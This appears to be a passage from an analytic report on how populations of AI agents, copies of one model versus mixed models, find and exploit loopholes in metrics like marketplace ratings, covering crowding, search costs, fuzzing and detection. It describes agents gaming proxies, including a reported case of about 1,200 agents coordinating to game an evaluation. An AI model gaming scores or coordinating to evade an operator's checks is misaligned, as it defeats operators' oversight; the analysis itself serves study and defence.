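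Similarity would not have prevented this. One hundred copies that had memorized the same answers would agree almost perfectly, and all their scores would be inflated. Mania's main theorem assumes that developers choose their entries without using the test questions, and the version for adaptive entries assumes that developers see only scores. A single leak of the questions violates both assumptions, no matter how few entries follow.

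The marketplace resembles Chatbot Arena more than ImageNet, because each seller has its own buyers. Suppose 100 copies give equally good service, each has 400 ratings, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star. The top seller's average will be about 0.13 stars too high through luck alone, just as it would be if the sellers all used different models. Four times as many ratings would halve that error, but wouldn't correct the bias from sellers who send the rating link only to happy buyers.

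## When does one exploit shared by all do more damage than many separate ones?

A shared exploit does more damage when the operator compares each score with a fixed pass mark, because almost every agent can then pass without deserving to. Separate exploits usually do more damage to a ranking, because they raise some agents' scores more than others'.

### From finding exploits to using them

The marketplace example again has 100 agents, either all of one type or split evenly among five, and each type has a 0.2 probability of being able to see any given loophole. This time, the agents search until each type has found every loophole it can see. Every agent uses the loopholes its type has found, and no type copies another.

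If the rating rules contain a single loophole, at least one agent exploits it in 20% of uniform populations and in 67% (1 − 0.8^5) of mixed ones. But at least half of the agents exploit it in 20% of uniform populations and only 6% of mixed ones. In a uniform population, either all 100 agents see the loophole or none do. In a mixed population, at least half of the agents exploit it only if at least three of the five types can see it.

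With ten loopholes, each type of agent has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing at least one. At least half of the agents have an exploit in 89% of uniform populations and 99% of mixed ones, so the mixed population is now more dangerous on this measure too.

| Loopholes | Uniform populations where at least half exploit | Mixed populations where at least half exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
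| 2 | 36% | 25% |
| 3 | 49% | 48% |
| 4 | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 89% | 99% |

The order reverses because the two populations have the same average share of exploiting agents, 20% with one loophole and 89% with ten, but vary around it by different amounts. A uniform population is always at 0% or 100%. A mixed population usually ends up fairly close to the average because its five types rarely all succeed or all fail, so it seldom reaches one half when the average is well below that, and seldom falls short when the average is well above it.

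Which population does more damage can depend on how many agents must have an exploit before the score stops being useful. With ten loopholes, every agent has an exploit in 89% of uniform populations but only 57% of mixed ones. The uniform population is therefore still the greater concern for an operator whose score stays useful as long as a few agents are honest.

Damage may also build up gradually, without a threshold. If it is proportional to the share of agents exploiting, the two populations do the same damage on average. If it grows with the square of that share, so that twice as many exploiters do four times the damage, the uniform population does more on average. With one loophole, the uniform population does 20% of the maximum damage on average and the mixed population does 7%. With ten loopholes, the figures are 89% and 82%.

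Even when most agents in a mixed population are gaming the proxy, they often use different exploits. With ten loopholes, at least half of the agents can use the same one in 89% of uniform populations but only 45% of mixed ones.

All the figures for mixed populations assume that the types' blind spots are unrelated. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, developers choose which capabilities to invest in, and a leaderboard scores every developer with the same weights. Developers with very different technology can still end up with similar capabilities, because the weights reward the same investments. If competition over one rating also makes types of sellers more alike, the results for a mixed population will move towards those for a uniform one.

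### Rankings and pass marks

An operator can use the same scores to rank sellers or to admit everyone above a pass mark. Suppose each seller's score is its service quality plus whatever it gains by gaming. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an exploit adds 2 to the score of any seller that uses it.

Before anyone uses the exploit, 16% of sellers clear a pass mark of 1. If every seller uses it, 84% clear the mark, although nobody's service has improved. As before, the ranking becomes less accurate only when some sellers use the exploit and others don't.

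| Share of sellers gaming | Correlation of score with quality | Average quality of the top 16% | Share clearing the pass mark | Average quality of those who clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.53 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.95 | 30% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.17 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.53 | 84% | 0.29 |

The pass mark gets worse with every additional seller that games. The ranking is worst when only some sellers game, but the most damaging share depends on which part of the ranking buyers use. The ranking's correlation with quality is lowest when half of the sellers game, but the top 16% are worse when only a fifth do. That fifth takes 78% of the top places, and many of those go to mediocre sellers. When half of the sellers game, they take 98% of the top places, but there are enough of them that only the better ones get in.

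With one loophole of this kind, a uniform population never damages the ranking. A mixed population damages it in about 67% of cases, because when one type sees the loophole, another almost always misses it. For the pass mark, the same number of undeserving sellers get through on average in both populations, but a few usually get through in a mixed population, while either none or many do in a uniform one.

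A ranking can also become less accurate when everybody has an exploit, if some exploits are worth more than others. If half of the sellers gain 2 and the other half gain 3, the correlation is 0.89, the same as if half had gained 1 and the rest nothing. This is realistic for a mixed population when there are many loopholes, since its types will often use different ones.

### Why differences in gaming ability matter

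The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a more general version of this problem. Each agent has a natural action, which is the score it would get without gaming, and a gaming ability. If η is the natural action and γ the gaming ability, the agent's score is

x = η + mβγ,

where β is how strongly the operator's decision depends on the score and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. If γ is the same for all agents, the score fully reveals η however much they game, since the operator can subtract the same amount from everyone. If γ varies, a high score may come from a good agent or from a skilled gamer, and the operator cannot tell which.

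One of their examples is a sales platform where sellers can pay for fake reviews. They think it plausible that quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated there, because unscrupulous sellers may also cut corners on their products. This makes the damage worse. If gains have standard deviation g, measured in standard deviations of quality, and correlation ρ with quality, the correlation between score and quality is

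(1 + ρg) / √(1 + g² + 2ρg).

When half of the sellers gain 2, g is 1. The correlation is 0.71 if gaming is unrelated to quality (ρ = 0), 0.50 if worse sellers tend to game more (ρ = −0.5), and 0.87 if better sellers tend to game more (ρ = +0.5).

Higher stakes widen the gaps between agents with different abilities. In the same example, doubling β would double the gains and lower the correlation from 0.71 to 0.45. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, similarly find that stronger incentives make an agent's behaviour reveal more about its gaming ability and less about its natural action. Agents of equal ability would all gain the same extra amount, so higher stakes would leave their ranking unchanged but push more of them over a pass mark.

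Copies of one model can differ in ability, though, because sellers may give them different tools or information. Agents that all use the same model can therefore game the proxy unevenly enough to spoil a ranking.

### Benchmarks with unequal preparation

Uneven gains can distort real rankings, such as those from language-model benchmarks. Some developers train their models on data similar to a benchmark's questions much more than others do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers prepared it more for the test. Their remedy is to give every model the same relevant training before comparing them, so that they all share the advantage.

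In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training every model on that benchmark's own training data. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average tau between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

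Natural Questions Open, a question-answering benchmark, had been an outlier, but its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with a method that needs no training data. Two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models quite differently before the adjustment and much more similarly after it.

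These results support the idea that advantages shared by all do little harm to a ranking. They don't isolate gaming, because training on relevant data can also give a model real skill. Benchmarks might also agree with each other and still fail to measure what users care about. The 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

### When a shared exploit ruins a ranking

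A ranking survives a shared exploit only if the exploit preserves the differences between agents, and it doesn't if the score has a maximum. Suppose no seller can score above 2, just as no average rating can exceed five stars. If every seller gains 2, all sellers of above-average quality reach the maximum, and buyers can't tell the best seller from one that is barely above average. The scores still have a correlation of 0.86 with quality because they separate the sellers in the worse half. But that is little help to buyers who look only at the first page, so a uniform population that finds such an exploit can destroy the most important part of the ranking, the top, all at once.

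Gaming may also take the place of real work. Frankel and Kartik leave this possibility out of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, where gaming affects only the score. Sellers who can get five stars without answering complaints may well stop answering them. If this lowers each seller's quality by 1 but its score still rises by 2, a uniform population stays in the correct order while buyers get much worse service from everyone. If only half of the sellers do this, the correlation between score and quality falls to 0.32, compared with 0.71 if their quality had not changed, because the sellers whose scores rose are also the ones whose quality fell.

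*Strategic Ranking* (2021) describes the more benign version of this race. Applicants compete on a single score and choose how much effort to put into it, and that effort is useful to whoever designed the ranking. In equilibrium, all applicants keep their original rank, so their extra work benefits only the designer. Sellers who race to game a rating also stay where they were, but their effort benefits no one.

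### How crowding changes the value of an exploit

Crowding means the value of an exploit depends on how many agents use it. In a ranking, an exploit is worth most to an agent that has it alone. If an exploit raises a seller's score by 2 and only one seller of average quality has it, that seller moves from the middle of the ranking to above 98% of the others. If half of the sellers have it, an average seller with the exploit ranks above about 74% of the others, and an average seller without it ranks above about 26%. If everyone has it, the average seller is back in the middle.

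But crowding gives no individual seller a reason to stop using the exploit. A seller who gives it up while everyone else keeps it falls from the middle of the ranking to the bottom 2%. In all three situations, the exploit raises a seller's position by about 48 percentage points. The ranking would be the same if every seller competed honestly, but no seller can bring that about alone.

Other exploits become less valuable as more agents use them, until they are hardly worth using. For instance, if more sellers hire people to write false reviews, the reviewers might charge more. An exploit that many agents use can also suddenly stop working for all of them, as happened to a group of investment funds in 2007.

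### The August 2007 losses

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most consistently profitable hedge funds lost large amounts of money within three days. They used computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to sell short, a way of betting that a share's price will fall. They balanced the two sides so that general rises and falls in the stock market would roughly cancel out. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%, although the wider market rose on the first two of the three days.

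Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they reconstructed events with a simple test strategy. Each day, the strategy bought American shares that had done badly the day before and sold short those that had done well, on the assumption that some of the price movements would reverse.

Before trading costs, the strategy Khandani and Lo studied earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. Over the same period, far more money went into funds of this kind, and by the start of 2007 the funds in one database held over $160 billion. Khandani and Lo attribute the gradual decline partly to crowding, as this growth brought more competition, but also to better trading technology and calmer markets.

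As the strategy earned less, funds typically borrowed more to keep their returns high. A fund that had invested two dollars for every dollar of its own capital in 1998 would have needed to invest almost nine by 2007 to earn the same return from the test strategy. Crowding therefore reduced the strategy's returns and made any loss more dangerous.

The sudden losses began on August 7, when the test strategy lost 1.16%. It lost another 2.83% the next day and 2.86% on August 9, for a total of 6.85%. In 2006, its returns had normally varied by about half a percentage point a day. These figures assume two dollars invested for every dollar of capital, so a fund that had invested eight would have lost about 27%. On August 10, the strategy gained 5.92%, which left it down 0.43% for the week.

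Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses in an unrelated market. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close its short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. The portfolios that overlapped most with the first fund's lost the most. Many funds had sold so much by August 10 that they missed part of the recovery.

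Each of these funds was well diversified, often with several hundred positions. That gave them little protection, because other funds had similar positions and needed to sell at the same time. The financial crisis of August 1998 had hardly damaged the test strategy. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because less money was invested in the strategy then, funds borrowed less, and fewer of them combined it with the kinds of investments that were in trouble.

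A follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), makes the collapse look less abrupt. Its simulations and records of individual trades suggest that funds started selling in July, with bursts on August 1 and August 6. Traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell seem to have withdrawn starting on August 8, which left fewer buyers for what the funds were selling. Khandani and Lo call both papers' conclusions tentative because all their evidence is indirect. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) also treats the episode as a case of crowding, and compares it to people rushing out of a crowded theatre.

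The funds weren't gaming a proxy, so the parallel with the marketplace is limited. Selling shares directly moves their prices, but a marketplace seller that stops using an exploit does not usually make it worthless to the others. A closer parallel would be all 100 sellers reaching five stars within two days. Buyers might then stop looking at the ratings, and every seller's exploit would lose its value at the same time.

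### Can identical agents avoid crowding?

If an exploit is worth less when more agents use it, agents should spread out over several. The naming games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* showed that copies of a language model are bad at this. Two papers from 2026 workshops at ICML, a machine-learning conference, examine why this happens and what losses it can cause.

In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study games in which players do better by choosing different actions. They prove that if agents start with identical parameters and learn by repeatedly adjusting them to improve their results, they must stay identical. The agents all end up choosing at random with the same probabilities, and often do worse than if they had divided the actions between them.

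Suppose that two sellers know two loopholes, A and B, and each loophole pays 1 to a seller that uses it alone and nothing if both use it. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two sellers choose A. Each can expect to earn

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the two sellers took different loopholes, each would earn 1. But identical sellers always have p = q and change both by the same amount. When both are more likely to choose A than B, each can earn more by shifting towards B, so both do. They settle at p = q = 0.5, where they choose the same loophole half the time and earn only 0.5 each.

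This equilibrium is unstable if the sellers can differ. If q drops slightly below one half, the first seller does better by choosing A more often, which gives the second a reason to choose it even less. In this small example, any difference grows until the sellers have divided the loopholes between them. In a more general analysis, Karuturi and colleagues derive a minimum diversity in the agents' design, below which the agents stay trapped. In their experiments with simple learning agents, language models and simulated firms, identical agents also suffered significant losses.

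The proof covers agents that start out identical and learn in the same way. Real sellers would serve different customers, and copies that learned from this experience would gradually diverge. It is hard to say whether they would diverge enough to avoid crowding onto one loophole. Such crowding also harms the agents more than the operator, because it leaves the other loopholes unused.

Crowding also does not always do much harm to those who crowd. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in a model of a hiring market where employers receive advice, for example from a shared algorithm. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

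The other workshop paper, *The Clone Game*, proves that a single attack can work on every agent in a population even when their total payoff is the highest possible and no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The agents may therefore have no reason to notice the danger. For instance, agents on the marketplace might all have learned the same excellent way of handling complaints. A customer who found wording that got an undeserved refund from one could then use it on all 100.

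The paper measures this risk by collision, which is how often agents choose the same action. It assumes that each attack works on every agent that chooses a certain action and on no others. The chance that an attack on one agent also works on another then equals the chance that the two chose the same action. For two different agents in a population of 100, that chance is 100% if all the agents behave alike and about 19% if they are divided equally among five actions. The result would not hold for a weakness that agents share even when they behave differently, such as a flaw in the model they all run on.

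The paper also introduces a learning rule that rewards agents for choosing rare actions. Across six simple games, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61% under Hedge, a standard learning rule, to 47%, which still left the agents far from safe. The added variety also lowered their total payoff to 94% of what they earned under Hedge.

### When agents can communicate

Identical agents can still divide up a search if they can communicate and agree on who does what. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents pooled their efforts to game one evaluation.

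Anthropic has seen agents divide up an authorised search for software flaws in a similar way. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually do better than many agents searching without a plan. In this experiment, one agent's mistake did not undermine the others' work, but Anthropic notes that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on each other's results.

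Identical agents can divide the search to avoid repeating each other's work, but they will still miss any loophole that their type can't find. Communication can therefore make a bigger difference in a mixed population, where one type can tell the others about a loophole they would never have found. In the example with one loophole, suppose that any type that finds it shares it with everyone. All 100 agents then exploit it in 67% of mixed populations, compared with 20% of uniform ones. Without sharing, all the agents would find it in only about one mixed population in 3,000.

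## What changes when another search costs almost nothing?

When another search takes almost no resources, each population reaches its limit sooner, and some loopholes that were previously not worth looking for become worth the search. Extra searches do not help copies of one model find a loophole that their type of model cannot detect.

### When another attempt is worth its price

A searcher gains on average from another attempt as long as

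p × V > c,

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of the exploit and c is the cost of the attempt. If p is one in a thousand and the exploit would earn a seller $1,000, an attempt is worth $1 on average. The seller should make it at 10 cents but not at $10. Some loopholes have been safe only for this reason. A patient lawyer might find a gap in the marketplace's rating rules within a month, but no seller of phone cases would pay a lawyer for a month to look.

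The chance of success falls with each failure, because a failure is evidence that the searcher may not be able to find the loophole at all. Suppose an agent in the ten-loophole example knows the probabilities (0.2 that it can see a given loophole, and 0.1 per attempt of finding one it can see) but not which loopholes it can see. After n failures, the probability that it can see a given loophole is

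0.2 × 0.9^n / (0.2 × 0.9^n + 0.8).

If the exploit is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $10, the agent should give up after 8 failures. At 10 cents an attempt, it should give up after 53. Making attempts 100 times cheaper therefore justifies fewer than seven times as many.

The table shows how many of the ten loopholes a group finds on average if one agent of each type follows this rule for every loophole.

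| Types searching | $10 per attempt | 10 cents per attempt | Free attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

When each search costs $10, one type of agent finds 57% of the loopholes it can see. At 10 cents it finds nearly all of them, so making search free adds almost nothing. Unlimited copies of one type still find only two loopholes on average, while five types find 6.7.

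The time needed to find a loophole can change much more. One agent that makes one attempt a day needs about 22 days for a 90% chance of finding a loophole it can see. If attempts become 100 times cheaper, the same budget pays for 100 copies, which together need about five hours. A uniform marketplace gets no such speedup in the 11% of cases where its one type of agent can't see any loophole, because extra copies will never find one.

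### Current prices

Echo's comparison of three models gives an idea of what a search costs in late 2026. Mitchell reports that the hunt cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The total was $355, or about $11 for each of the 31 issues that tests confirmed at High severity. For the price of one hunt with Mythos, a searcher could run GLM-5.3 nearly 14 times. Whether that would be a better purchase depends on how much those runs would repeat each other.

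Prices are also falling quickly, though estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another of about 3-fold a year for a set of competition mathematics problems. At 10-fold a year, a $10 attempt would cost 10 cents after two years. However, a benchmark score is only a rough guide to how well a model finds loopholes.

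### Costs that remain

Searching is only part of the expense. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* counts machines and electricity among the costs of automated bug search, along with paying people to sort, file and fix the bugs. If a person earning $60 an hour needed half an hour to check each of the 446 findings from Echo's models, checking would cost $13,380, about 38 times as much as the models. Making search free would lower the total bill by less than 3%. Checking is hard to skip because the models' own judgements are unreliable. Testing showed that the package issue Echo's models had disagreed about was of Low severity.

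Somebody gaming a score can often check more cheaply than somebody looking for software flaws, since the score itself shows whether a trick works. But a test on a live marketplace requires an account with real sales, and perhaps a listing fee, and it can get the seller banned. If each test has a chance d of costing the seller an amount L, the rule becomes

p × V > c + d × L.

Suppose one test in 10,000 leads to a ban, and a ban costs $20,000 in lost sales. The risk costs $2 per test on average, so the attempt that was worth $1 no longer pays, even if the search is free. The threat of a ban protects a metric only against tricks that agents have to test in public. An agent that can read the scoring rules, or build a copy of the scoring system, can make thousands of attempts in private and risk a penalty only once.

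### Why new finds become so expensive

In the ten-loophole example, a type has either a decent chance of finding a loophole or no chance. For real searchers, there are also loopholes they might find only once in a million attempts. When each attempt takes a lot of effort, these look just like blind spots. Searchers can reach them once attempts take little effort, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply as the loopholes get rarer.

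Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of bugs found rises with the number of machines, running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. They propose three laws for a fuzzer that chooses its inputs at random. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. Finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each additional bug. The chance of finding one particular bug in a given time rises roughly in proportion to the number of machines until the bug is likely to be found, then levels off. On Google's test suite, one machine took five hours and 40 minutes to find a set of vulnerabilities that 512 machines would find in under a minute.

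Böhme and Falk estimated the speed of 512 machines by dividing the times from single-machine runs by 512, as if all the machines shared every discovery immediately. The law about speed therefore follows from their method. The law about new bugs is more informative, because it reflects how quickly discoveries slowed during real runs. Even that law may overstate the gains for rivals who don't share their discoveries. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that learned from their own discoveries but did not share them gained little more from running in parallel than 32 fuzzers that did not learn at all.

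The explanation is that a few bugs are easy to find and a great many are very hard. If an attempt has a chance pᵢ of finding bug i, then n attempts find on average

S(n) = [1 − (1 − p₁)^n] + [1 − (1 − p₂)^n] + …

different bugs. Suppose there are ten loopholes, and a type's chances of finding them in one attempt are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in ten billion. A thousand attempts then find about 2.7 loopholes, 10,000 find 3.7 and 100,000 find 4.7. Each additional loophole costs ten times as many attempts. This pattern would not hold if all the loopholes were equally hard to find, or if only one were left.

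Adding a different type can help far more than adding attempts. Suppose the thousand attempts are divided among five types. Each type has the same ten chances, but matched to the loopholes in its own random order, so a loophole nearly impossible for one type may be easy for another. Together they find about 6.9 loopholes. One type would need about 13 million attempts to find as many. If prices fall 10-fold a year, the same budget would cover that many attempts in just over four years. Actual AI models differ much less than these five types do, since all ten models in HoF-Bench found the same 21 flaws. The real advantage must therefore be smaller.

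### A challenge to the laws

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, think their results might conflict with Böhme and Falk's laws about speed and new bugs. Their tool, later renamed UltraFuzz, has a central scheduler that gives processor cores different inputs so that they don't repeat each other's work. They ran it on 12 programs using 4 to 128 core-hours, and compared it with an ordinary fuzzer that ran on one core for the same total time. The parallel version reached 9% more execution paths on average with 4 core-hours and 28% more with 128, even though coordination takes time and would be expected to make it slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues explain that cores working at the same time spend more effort on promising inputs than one core working through them in order.

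This contradicts the assumption that many machines can at best match one machine that runs for longer. It has less bearing on the resources needed for new discoveries. On one program, BoringSSL, 32 times the resources raised the number of paths only from 1,100 to 1,544, and the number rose no more than 4.6-fold on any of the 12 programs. FreeType, however, does not fit the law about new bugs well. The later doublings of resources added far more paths there than the early ones, both for the new tool and for the ordinary fuzzer. These figures also count paths rather than bugs, so they can't settle how the resources needed to find new bugs grow.

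### Creative and uncreative searchers

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use one formula for both kinds of growth. They write the rate of new discoveries at the nth attempt as

R = C × n^(−α),

where C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly it falls. A low α indicates a creative searcher who keeps finding new things after the easy ones have gone. The value α = 1 is a dividing line:

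- if α is above 1, the total number of finds approaches a ceiling;
- if α is exactly 1, the total grows with the logarithm of n, as in Böhme and Falk's law about new bugs;
- if α is below 1, the total grows like n^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

Lohn and Jackson put α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for the crowd in a bug bounty programme. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts find about four times as many bugs. By their estimates of C, the fuzzer starts much faster, finding 85.5 bugs a week compared with 6 for the crowd. But if the fuzzer's α is 3, it will find only about 43 more bugs after the first week, however long it runs. The crowd would find about 97 more by the end of the first year and over 400 within ten years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that more computing power is worth buying only while the searcher is creative enough to keep finding new bugs.

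The figures come from different software and are rough, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge. They also imply that fuzzers stop finding bugs, while Böhme and Falk saw fuzzers keep finding them slowly. The comparison is still useful for the marketplace because the 0.4 describes a whole crowd that newcomers keep joining. The low α may therefore be due as much to differences between people as to each person's creativity, and a uniform population has no such supply of newcomers.

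### Can prompts, tools and chance make copies different?

Randomness makes copies find different things for a while, but each copy has the same odds of finding any given thing. One hundred copies that each make one attempt therefore find as much on average as one copy that makes 100 separate attempts. Making the output more random can flatten the odds somewhat, so that unusual ideas come up more often, but good ideas then come up less often.

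A new prompt or tool can change the odds more directly. If an instruction to examine how the rating link is sent raises a search's chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand, it helps as much as making each search a thousand times cheaper. When Böhme and Falk asked for reactions to their paper, several security practitioners likewise argued that improving a fuzzer is better than running it on more machines. One noted that better ways of changing the inputs can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude.

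Whether extra searches by one type can match a diverse population depends on whether that type's blind spots come from the model or from its setup. In the ten-loophole example, suppose that each new prompt has a 2% chance of revealing any given loophole that the original setup misses. The original setup finds two loopholes on average, and 44 more prompts would raise this to 6.7, as many as five types find. With enough prompts, the model would find all ten. But if half of the model's blind spots remained under every prompt, the average could never exceed six, so even unlimited prompts would not match the five types.

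Trying 44 prompts is easy when each search takes little effort, so even a small real effect of the prompt would undermine the distinction between copies and different types. The evidence is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, different personas helped groups of agents much less than different models did, and copies had trouble diverging in the naming games. Tools and information seem to matter more than personas, since agents that could read the scoring code found a trick that the others never used. An operator should therefore not treat 100 sellers as copies just because they use one model, especially if they have different data and software.

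### Why competitors may choose the same model

Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs very little. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the most capable models. Training a comparable model from scratch is far more expensive, so the number of searchers can grow much faster than the number of types. Sellers can also differ without training a model, since renting another one can cost as little as $22 at Echo's prices, but they may still have reasons not to.

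Economists have studied a similar choice in research. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) note that independent teams often make the same discovery because much of the knowledge they build on is public. They show that the market produces too many of these duplicate discoveries if only the winner of a race gets a reward and that reward is the discovery's whole value.

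A small example shows how rivals can end up too alike. Two sellers are looking for the only exploit, and whoever finds it first takes the whole prize. Model A finds it with probability 0.5 and model B with probability 0.3. Two copies of A either both find it or both miss it, and each is equally likely to be first. If both sellers use A, each can expect 0.25 of the prize. A seller who switches to B can expect only

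0.3 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.225,

so both stay with A. They find the exploit 50% of the time, although A and B together would have found it 65% of the time. Society loses from this kind of duplication in medical research, but here the operator benefits.

The conclusion depends on the figures. One seller would switch if B's chance were above one third. More rivals also make switching more attractive. If 100 sellers use A, each can expect 0.5% of the prize, while one who switches to B can expect over 15%. The literature is similarly divided. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find that neither firms nor society prefers similar projects for their own sake. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, finds that more intense competition leads to more varied projects and less duplication.

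Whether sellers converge may therefore depend on whether they compete in a ranking or only have to reach a pass mark. In a ranking, an exploit helps a seller most when no one else has it, which is a reason to search with an unusual model. With a pass mark, one seller's success takes nothing from another, so every seller does best with the model most likely to find an exploit. If they agree on which model that is, they all choose it. Pass marks are also the rules that a shared exploit damages most.

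### Trading bots on low-fee blockchains

Trading bots show what competitors do when attempts become very cheap. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Users pay a fee for each transaction, based partly on the computation it needs, which is measured in "gas". Many exchanges run on blockchains, and a bot can profit by buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. On networks such as Base, which has low fees, bots can't see other users' pending trades, so many send transactions without knowing whether a profitable trade exists. Each transaction checks prices on dozens of exchanges and trades only if it finds a profit.

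Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes one such bot on Base. Each successful trade earned it $0.12 for a fee of $0.02, but it made about 350 failed attempts for every success. By the cost rule, the strategy is profitable only if a failed attempt costs less than $0.10 / 350, or about 0.03 cents. At a cent per attempt, the bot would lose about $3.40 for each success. Across several networks, such bots used more than half of all gas and paid less than a tenth of the fees. Two operators made over 80% of the failed attempts on Base, so a large number of attempts can come from only a few searchers.

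Cheaper attempts can lead searchers to make more attempts rather than more profit. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models bots that keep entering until their expected profit is zero. In a simplified version of the model, bots compete for opportunities worth r in total and pay c per attempt, so they make r/c attempts. Halving the cost doubles the number of attempts but leaves total spending the same. Data from the Base network are consistent with this. After an upgrade in March 2024 made Base much cheaper to use, the gas that such bots consumed rose 184-fold by June 2025, compared with 11.4-fold for everything else. Base also increased its capacity in that period, so lower fees were not the only cause.

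Some bots even keep searching when further attempts are unprofitable. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) counted nearly 1.4 billion transactions on three blockchains that changed nothing except for the fee paid. These made up 37% of all transactions on Base but only 2.6% on Ethereum, where fees are higher and a filtering service keeps out many failed attempts. Including the cost of failures, most bots that searched blindly for price differences on Base lost money. An operator therefore can't assume that agents will leave a loophole alone just because searching for it is unprofitable on average.

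Wu and Öz's more recent *To Wait or To Probe* compares search methods using 21.4 million successful trades and 985.6 million failed attempts on Base between June 2025 and February 2026. Bots that searched blindly made about 95% of the failed attempts but only 23% of the successful trades. They failed about 192 times per success, compared with about three times for bots that worked out a trade on their own computers before sending it. But the blind searchers did relatively well when two new tokens appeared in September 2025, before the other bots had added them to their systems. Most of the newcomers left within weeks. Blind searching did not replace other methods even though attempts cost so little, and each method had opportunities that suited it.

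The bots differ from agents that game a score because their trades can usefully bring prices into line and because new opportunities keep appearing. A failed attempt now is weak evidence of whether another will fail two seconds later, so the same bot can sensibly keep trying indefinitely. A marketplace with fixed rules has a limited number of loopholes, so each failure gives another copy of the same agent a reason to stop.

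Base later raised the cost of an attempt, which tests the cost rule. Between December 2025 and February 2026, it introduced a minimum fee and raised it in steps to 25 times its initial level. The share of blind searchers among active bots fell from 22.0% to 8.4%. Bots that made many attempts for small gains were the most likely to disappear, while those whose successes were valuable enough kept searching. Wang and colleagues found that the gas used by such bots fell by 28% between October and February. Other market changes overlapped with some of the fee increases, so the fees may not explain the whole decline.

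In an earlier change to Base, in July 2025, the network began to confirm transactions in smaller batches, which at first left less room for bots that checked many exchanges in one transaction. Many of these bots left, and those that remained checked fewer exchanges at a time. But the change didn't raise the price of each attempt, and the average blind searcher made more than four times as many attempts, so the total number of failures hardly changed.

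## Which population is easier for the operator to detect and patch?

A uniform population is usually easier to detect and patch, because each exploit shifts many scores at once and there are fewer exploits to patch. But it also gives the operator less time to act and can lead them to underestimate how many loopholes remain.

### One large jump or many small ones

Suppose each seller's weekly average rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 stars, and an exploit adds 0.3 stars. The average across all 100 sellers has a standard deviation of only 0.02 stars. If all 100 sellers start using the exploit in the same week, this average rises by 15 standard deviations, which is far too much to be chance. If only the 20 sellers of one type start, it rises by three standard deviations. One seller acting alone raises it by 0.15 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. Checking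 sellers individually doesn't help much, because about seven honest sellers in 100 will have an equally good week by chance.

The operator still has to explain a visible jump. All 100 ratings might have risen because every seller switched to a faster courier. In a mixed population, the operator can compare the suspicious sellers with others whose scores did not move, but a uniform population has no honest sellers to use for comparison. An operator who watches only the ranking may not notice anything in the uniform case, because the order stays the same.

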